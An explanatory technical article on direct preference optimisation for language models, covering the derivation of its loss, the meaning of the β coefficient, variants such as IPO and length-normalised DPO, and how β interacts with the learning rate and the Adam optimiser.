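# Direct preference optimisation: the objective, its hyperparameters, and how they behave in iterative and staged training

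## What preference training is and where DPO fits

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has preferred one answer to the other. Training raises the probability the model gives the preferred answer relative to the other's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

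They reported that DPO worked without significant tuning of its hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training starts. Practice turned out less forgiving. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts, the paper appeared in May 2023 and for months no clearly influential model used the method. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 changed that in the autumn, and both depended on a lower learning rate than people had been trying. (Lambert worked on both models, so this is a first-hand account and also an interested one.)

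### How a language model scores an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Multiplying many small probabilities soon gives a number too small to work with, so in practice people add their logarithms instead. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.08. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.22, which add up to −2.53, the logarithm of 0.08. A 300-token answer with a log-probability of −0.7 for each token has a total of −210. Long answers therefore have much lower totals than short ones even when every token is unsurprising, so some variants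 of DPO divide the total by the number of tokens. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers.

Pretraining on web text produces a base model, which does little except continue text. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the names of calendar years. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers, so that it answers a question and then stops. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the log-probability of each answer token, leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss.

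An SFT example gives the model one answer to imitate, with no information about what a worse answer would look like. A preference pair adds this information by including both a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. A person may label which answer is better, though Lambert notes that a strong model now does this in most popular DPO datasets.

### The older route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

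The standard method before DPO came from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to these rankings. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for quality. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts. Human raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

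A ranking contains no scores, so fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

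Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. This model of preferences cannot represent judges who collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so it simplifies real preferences. To build the reward model, developers usually copy the SFT model, give it an output layer that produces one number, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs.

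In the reinforcement-learning stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process finds answers that the reward model overrates. True quality then falls while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model:

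$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy, subtracting each answer's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy, and averaging the results. A KL of zero means that the two models are identical on these prompts. If the policy's answers are typically about twenty times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the KL is about 3. The KL term penalises the policy heavily for writing answers the reference model would almost never write, but only lightly for dropping some of the answers the reference model would write. The coefficient β controls the strength of this penalty.

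InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now the more common choice for reasoning models, does not use that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average, so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. In its standard form it also divides by the spread of the scores. When all the answers in a group get the same score, the differences are zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal. The scores can come from a reward model or, for mathematics, from a program that checks the final answer. GRPO is the natural comparison for versions of DPO that also learn from freshly generated answers.

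### What DPO removes

DPO keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reference model and the KL-penalised objective, but drops the separate reward model, the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the need to generate text while training. This is possible because, once the objective is rearranged, how much the policy has raised an answer's probability relative to the reference model can serve as that answer's reward. Training then becomes a classification problem in which the policy's log-probabilities should identify the preferred of two answers. Each pair requires only four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and under the reference model, and a developer can compute the reference model's two in advance.

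However, in basic DPO the policy generates no text during training, so training addresses the mistakes in the dataset rather than those the policy would make now. In the comparisons that Lambert reviews, DPO and its relatives perform "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. Developers still use them widely because they take little compute and are quick to iterate on, and because the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

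### The settings

The β in DPO is the same coefficient as in the KL-penalised objective, so a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model. Whether a real training run gets near that optimum depends on the other settings.

The learning rate determines how far the model's weights move at each update. It normally follows a schedule, rising from near zero over the first few per cent of training (the warm-up) and then declining. Fine-tuning requires small values. Lambert gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers used a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. DPO rates are usually lower than SFT rates.

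The batch size is the number of pairs the optimiser averages over for each update, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. A dataset of 64,000 pairs in batches of 128 therefore gives 500 updates per epoch. Larger batches give less noisy estimates of the right direction for each update and so tolerate a higher learning rate, which makes a reported learning rate hard to interpret without the batch size.

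The last choice is the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model that had produced the answers in the pairs. If that model wasn't available, they first trained one to imitate the chosen answers, so that the data would be closer to what the reference model itself produces. When training runs over several rounds, the developer can keep the original reference model throughout or replace it with a newer copy of the policy. Replacing it lets the policy drift much further in total at the same β, because the drift is then penalised relative to the newer copy.

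### Offline, iterative, semi-online and online training

The original DPO is offline, meaning that the preference pairs are fixed before training starts. In iterative DPO, the model generates its own pairs as it learns.

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a set.
2. A reward model scores them, or a checking program marks them right or wrong.
3. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. With right-or-wrong marking, the developer draws one answer at random from each pile.
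4. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place the different loops on one scale, the synchronisation interval $s$. This is the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates answers.

| Loop | When the generating model changes | Interval $s$ |
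|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | Infinite |
| Iterative | After each full pass through the prompts | One round |
| Semi-online | Every few updates | 5, 10 or 100 in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments |
| Online | After every update | 1 |

Strictly, "on-policy" answers come from the current policy, but Lambert points out that work on preference training often extends the term to answers from the checkpoint at which DPO started. A dataset can therefore be on-policy in this looser sense and still be offline, as in the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues first proposed.

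Generating new pairs changes the training data in ways that nobody directly chose. If the answers to a mathematics problem are all right or all wrong, they can't form a pair, and the problem drops out of that step. Lanchantin and colleagues lost roughly half of their mathematics problems in each batch this way. As a model improves, the easy problems should drop out and some of the hard ones should come in, so the training set becomes harder.

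In a curriculum, the developer deliberately orders or stages the training data, for instance by starting with pairs in which one answer is obviously better and ending with pairs of similar quality. Ordinary training shuffles all the pairs together. A curriculum can use a fixed offline dataset or newly generated answers, so the decision to use one is separate from the choice of training loop.

### How researchers measure the result

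Chat benchmarks use a strong language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same prompt, and the score is the share of wins. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder prompts. Some evidence supports using such judges. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while the humans agreed with one another 65% of the time. But with the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. AlpacaEval now offers a length-controlled win rate to offset the bias towards length.

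Scores also depend on the judge model. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 83.1% with one version of GPT-4 as judge and 60.1% with GPT-4o. Win rates from papers that used different judges are not comparable, so these benchmarks are safe only for ranking models within a single experiment.

Fixed-answer benchmarks don't need a judge, because a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH500 contains 500 harder, competition-style ones. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of their post-training benchmarks with the set-up held constant, so a one-point gain from a new β may be noise. Test problems can also leak into training data. The Tülu 3 team found problems from the MATH benchmark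 in NuminaMath, a popular training set. Judged and fixed-answer benchmarks are worth using together because, as Lambert warns, repeated preference training can raise chat scores while making the model worse at mathematics and coding.

KL divergence can be used as a measurement as well as a penalty. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs with different methods and strengths of regularisation, they plotted average reward against KL from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL. This test is rarely possible because nobody has the true reward for ordinary conversation, but KL is still informative without it. In experiments that Lambert summarises, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task alone, closely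 tracked how much the model had forgotten of its earlier tasks.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence can help in choosing DPO's settings. Mathematical analysis can show what β does at the optimum, or what repeated training converges to, but only under assumptions that real runs violate (unlimited data, an optimiser that reaches the minimum). Controlled sweeps vary β or the learning rate while holding the model and the preference pairs fixed. They are the clearest way to attribute a difference in results to a setting, but the best value they find is specific to that model and dataset.

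Experiments with repeated rounds or ordered data are closer to how developers now train. Their results are harder to interpret, because the data, the reference model and the policy may all change together, and a gain could come from any of them. Finally, developers publish the settings of models they have released. Those settings worked well enough for release at a scale few academic experiments can match, but developers seldom publish the alternatives they tried and rejected.

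## How the DPO loss is derived and what β means in it

The DPO loss can be derived from the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning in a few lines of algebra, and the derivation gives β an exact meaning. That meaning holds only at the optimum of the loss, which does not exist for some preference pairs. The derivation also relies on assumptions that real models and datasets break.

### From the KL-penalised objective to a loss on pairs

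Rafailov and colleagues start from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO optimises. Writing the KL divergence as an average log-ratio and dividing by −β turns it into a minimisation for each prompt $x$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]$$

The next step folds the reward into the reference model. Define a new distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential bonus for its reward:

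$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

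If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point, the optimal policy at β = 1 makes the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as probable as the other. At β = 0.1 the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

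$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the term that nobody can compute cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains only the two models. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and maximising the likelihood of the labels, gives the DPO loss:

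$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big] - \big[\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and Δ is the margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. Training normally starts with the two models identical, so every margin begins at zero and every pair has an initial loss of ln 2, about 0.69. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

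Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality in principle. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be written as an implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. These constants change neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution.

### What β fixes at the optimum

Suppose a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The expected loss for this pair is

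$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

and its slope is zero when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$. Solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 80% agreement the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.39. The best margin is then 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 139 nats at β = 0.01 (a nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). Both policies predict the same 80%, but the one with the smaller β must move further from the reference model to do so. In this sense, a larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same effect for the rejected answer, whose probability must fall further to fit a given rate of preference when β is smaller.

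A margin of 13.9 nats multiplies the odds of A over B by about a million, but the change per token is small because answers are long. If the whole change fell on one 300-token answer, each token's probability would change by about 5% on average. At β = 0.01, each token's probability would have to change by a factor of about 1.6, which would make the model very different.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) adds that the coefficient in the loss is a ratio, $\beta = \lambda/s$, where λ is the weight on the KL penalty and $s$ measures how noisy the annotators' choices are for a given difference in reward. The usual derivation sets $s$ to 1. With noisier annotators, the same KL penalty corresponds to a smaller β, so the right β depends partly on who or what labelled the data.

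### Pairs with unanimous labels

If annotators always prefer A, then $p = 1$ and the best margin is infinite. The loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ keeps falling as the margin grows, whether β is 0.01 or 10, and only a policy that gives B a probability of zero minimises it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) objected in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty in DPO restrains the policy less as preferences get closer to unanimous, and not at all when they are unanimous.

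Unanimous preference data are common, even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. If the true preference rate is 80%, three independent labels will all agree about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that preference datasets often hold only one comparison per prompt. Most of the pairs DPO trains on therefore have no finite optimum like the one in the 80% example.

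Azar and colleagues showed the consequence in small simulations. With three possible answers and one comparison of each pair, DPO eventually gave all the probability to the overall winner at every regularisation strength tested. In a larger test they used 1,000 answers of equal quality and 1,000 random comparisons, so the correct policy was the uniform reference model. DPO instead concentrated on answers that had won by luck, and stronger regularisation barely helped. These simulations gave every answer its own free parameter and ran close to convergence. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers and usually trains for only one or a few epochs, so a normal run may not reach the same result.

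Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They first wrote a general objective that covers both methods:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Under Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO corresponds to choosing the log-odds for Ψ, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which has no upper limit. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has something finite to balance. The loss for a labelled pair becomes a squared distance from a fixed target:

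$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The table gives the best margins for a prompt with two possible answers at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 every finite entry is ten times larger.

| Share preferring A | Best margin under DPO (nats) | Best margin under IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

The log-odds also affect pairs that are nearly unanimous. Going from 96% to 99% agreement adds about as much to DPO's optimal margin as going from 50% to 80%. In one of Azar and colleagues' simulations, DPO favoured an answer that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time, while IPO favoured an answer that beat every rival 75% of the time.

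IPO fixes the missing optimum, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking for every kind of preferences. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that, for any fixed way of sampling the answers in the pairs, some set of preferences exists in which one answer beats all the others head to head and IPO still fails to rank it first. IPO does preserve the correct order when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

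### What stops DPO short of infinity

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start, when Δ = 0, its size is β/2. By the time βΔ reaches 5 it has shrunk to less than 1% of β, so each further nat takes more training than the last. Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance $t$, below which a pair's slope is too small to matter. The margin then stops at

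$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{t} - 1\right)$$

provided β is more than twice $t$. The tolerance stands for the noise in the updates, the declining learning rate and the limited number of steps. In Kruzhilov's runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average margins roughly followed the shape of this curve as β varied. No property of the preferences appears in the formula. For a unanimous pair, the training schedule decides where the policy stops (β matters too, partly because it scales the size of each update).

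Azar and colleagues point out that stopping early is a form of regularisation. Developers can also change the loss. One variant that Kruzhilov lists, cDPO, assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and treats every pair as if annotators had agreed at a rate of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 22 nats.

Unanimous labels are also a problem for ordinary RLHF, because a reward model could fit them perfectly only by assigning infinite rewards. In practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting unintentionally keeps the final policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also attributes DPO's over-optimisation to an implicit reward that is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term.

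### When DPO and reinforcement learning give different answers

The claim that DPO and RLHF share an optimum holds only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data cover the possible answers, and the model can represent the optimal policy.

The Bradley–Terry condition matters least when comparing DPO with RLHF. Azar and colleagues proved that even when it fails, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same data, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Cyclic preferences, which violate the condition, are a problem for both methods, so they give no reason to choose one over the other.

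DPO and RLHF differ in the coverage they need. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the pairs, and only on their probabilities relative to each other. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data compare only A and B. Lowering the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability goes to C, which nobody has rated. If the reference model would never write C, the KL divergence is now infinite. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, built a counterexample of this kind and used it to prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a near-optimal policy, meaning that no policy may make any answer more than some fixed number of times as probable as the reference model does. RLHF needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because it samples from the policy and penalises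 drift from the reference in those samples. If the learned rewards never exceed $R$ in size, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most $2R/\beta$, whereas DPO has no such bound.

Real language models give every answer a nonzero probability, so the infinite case doesn't occur. But the bound on DPO's error grows with the coverage constant, which is extremely large for long texts. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to cover enough for the strongest models.

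Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty measured on answers the policy generates during training. They used the task of summarising Reddit posts, with three runs per setting.

| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
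| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO penalises KL directly, so its lower KL is expected. Its higher win rates are better evidence, since they suggest that some of DPO's drift did not help. HyPO also has an extra coefficient to tune, which may account for part of its lead.

Good coverage is not enough if the model can't represent the right policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so most reward functions match no policy the model can express. DPO then fits the nearest reward function the model can express, and which one is nearest depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

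Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the first answer always lowers that of the second. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ. This makes the second answer, which is the best, less likely than before training, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. This happens even with unlimited, correctly labelled data and a reference model that gives the answers equal probability. RLHF would lower θ instead, because it optimises the policy's average reward.

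A model with one parameter is an extreme case, and a model with billions can represent many more reward functions. But the proof assumes a large β, so a strong pull towards the reference model limits how far the policy moves in the wrong direction without correcting the direction, which depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that it can fit rewards the policy can't represent, and they report that it beat DPO on held-out human preferences.

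### Conventions that reverse or rescale β

Azar and colleagues write τ for what most papers call β, which is harmless. Chen and colleagues weight the KL term by 1/β, so their β is the inverse of the standard one. Their β of 10 is 0.1 in the usual notation, and their finding that a large β makes training unstable applies to a small β in that notation.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, uses the standard loss, so the β values need no conversion, but calls a larger β "higher alignment pressure" and describes β as inversely related to the pull towards the reference model. At the optimum, a larger β strengthens that pull. The phrase makes more sense for short runs far from the optimum, such as Pollanen's 200 steps, because a larger β also increases the gradients.

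Length-normalised DPO changes the scale itself. It divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

*Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, explains that a summed log-ratio grows with the number of tokens, so when two answers differ in length, part of the gap between their rewards reflects length rather than quality. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in a chosen answer of 250 tokens and a rejected answer of 500. The standard margin is 5 − 10 = −5 nats, as if training had shifted the policy towards the rejected answer, while the length-normalised margin is zero.

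*Limite 1B* sets β to 5, as do *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025). In the standard loss, that value would keep the model extremely close to the reference model, since the best margin for a pair with 80% agreement would be only 0.28 nats for the whole answer. In the length-normalised loss, the best margin is 0.28 nats per token. When both answers have 500 tokens, that adds up to 139 nats, the same as β = 0.01 gives in the standard loss. Dividing β by the answer length in tokens therefore converts it roughly to the standard scale.

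The conversion is exact only if every answer has that length. With β = 5, a pair of 100-token answers trains as if β were 0.05, and a pair of 2,000-token answers as if it were 0.0025. When the two answers in a pair differ in length, each log-ratio has a different multiplier, so no single standard β reproduces the loss. Length normalisation also departs from the derivation from the KL-penalised objective, which gives one β for all answers. Khorasani and colleagues therefore warn that matching the two β values doesn't make the KL regularisation equal.

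Evidence on whether length normalisation helps is mixed. *Tulu 3* compared length-normalised DPO with standard DPO and with SimPO, a variant that has no reference model, and only the length-normalised version improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added length normalisation to a loss that weights some tokens more than others, and scores clearly fell on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, even with β raised to 2.0 to compensate. That value may have been the wrong equivalent, in which case the drop is due more to the choice of β than to normalisation.

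## How β and the learning rate together set the size of an update

β determines how far the policy is from the reference model at the optimum of the loss. It also multiplies every gradient during training, much as the learning rate does. Changing β therefore changes both the policy that training converges towards and the speed of convergence, and with a very small β a run may end before the policy has changed much. How strongly β affects the speed depends mostly on the optimiser.

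### The gradient of the loss

An optimiser changes the model's weights θ rather than the margin itself, so the slope with respect to the margin, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is only part of the gradient. The other part is how the margin responds to the weights. Rafailov and colleagues give the full gradient, which for a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\;\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\;\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

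(The derivation in their appendix swaps the chosen and rejected answers inside σ. The version in the body of the paper is correct.)

The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−βΔ) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer beats the chosen one. It is 0.5 when βΔ is 0, 0.12 when βΔ is 2, and 0.88 when βΔ is −2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones without this weight, and on the summarisation task the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

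Because every pair starts with a slope of −β/2, doubling β doubles the first gradient. Later the β inside the sigmoid matters too:

| Margin (nats) | Size of slope at β = 0.01 | Size of slope at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.0062 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 |
| +50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 |

At β = 0.01 the loss has almost the same slope for all three pairs, but at β = 0.1 the slope for the wrongly ordered pair is about 150 times that for the well-separated one. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe the same effect in SimPO, whose loss has a similar form, and argue that β acts as a filter on pairs that are already far apart. Because SimPO has no reference model, its margins differ between pairs from the first step, whereas in DPO the filtering begins only when training has spread the margins out.

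### Plain gradient descent

Plain (stochastic) gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. A step on one pair changes that pair's margin by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,g^2\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $g$ is the length of the vector in the bracket above. It appears squared because a longer vector both moves the weights further and makes the margin respond more to each movement. At the start, only the product ηβ matters. A run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³ takes the same first step as one with β = 0.02 and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

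Kruzhilov measured how the gradient scales with β on Qwen3-4B with HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 36,000 preference pairs. The average gradient at the first logged step was 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005 and 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.002. The ratio of the gradient to β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

Most methods related to DPO also have β as a leading factor in the gradient, but IPO's loss has a slope of −1/β at zero margin, so a smaller β gives a larger first step. At β = 0.1, the initial slope has magnitude 10 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO, so under plain gradient descent a learning rate tuned for one would be wrong for the other by a factor of 200.

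### What Adam hides

Hardly anyone trains language models with plain gradient descent. The usual choice is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient ($m$) and squared gradient ($v$). It changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, that prevents division by zero. If every gradient doubles, both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ double and the step stays the same. Kingma and Ba list this among the optimiser's advantages in *Adam* (2014). As *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) summarises it, the size of an update under plain gradient descent follows the learning rate times the gradient, while under Adam it follows the learning rate alone.

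The cancellation is exact under two conditions, which *Unit Scaling* (2023) states: ε must be zero, and the multiplier must stay constant over time. The leading β in DPO's gradient is constant, so it cancels almost completely. The weight σ(−βΔ) changes during training and differs between pairs, so Adam can't cancel it in the same way. Adam therefore removes β's effect on the size of the first steps but keeps its effect on which pairs count. (It also offsets some of the slowdown when all the weights shrink together, because $v$ shrinks with them.)

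The original DPO experiments used RMSprop, which also divides by the recent size of the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.5 for summarisation and kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶. Under plain gradient descent, that change would have made the first steps five times larger. With RMSprop it made little difference to their size, which may be why the coupling between β and the learning rate got so little attention.

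The effect of β on step size returns when the gradients become so small that ε matters. Let $m_h$ and $v_h$ be the running averages without the leading β. Kruzhilov rewrites the step as

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_h}{\sqrt{v_h}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

The step is half its normal size when β equals $\epsilon/\sqrt{v_h}$, and still 10% below normal when β is nine times that threshold. Well below the threshold, the step is proportional to β, as in plain gradient descent. Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from gradient logs. At the start of training, it was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on the UltraFeedback dataset and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Both values fell as the gradients grew. Common values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, are at least 900 times larger.

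However, the halving point is proportional to ε. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ would move the halving point for Qwen3-4B to 0.0065 and make steps noticeably short at any β below about 0.06. A larger ε can therefore bring the coupling back at ordinary settings, which is worth checking in online training. Clipping large gradients also raises the halving point.

Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on UltraFeedback show a stronger slowdown than this formula predicts. With β at 10⁻⁶ or below, the policy stayed close to the reference model for six epochs, while at β = 0.001 it clearly learned. Kruzhilov estimates that at β = 10⁻⁶, ε should have shortened the steps by only about 40% at the start and by less later, which seems too little to keep the policy so close to the reference model. But this estimate is an average over all the trained weights, and ε slows the weights with the smallest gradients far more, so ε could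 still be the cause.

### A threshold model of where training stops

Kruzhilov's tolerance $t$ is the slope below which a pair stops moving. It also predicts how far a pair moves at different values of β under plain gradient descent. As before, the stopping margin is $\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\right)$.

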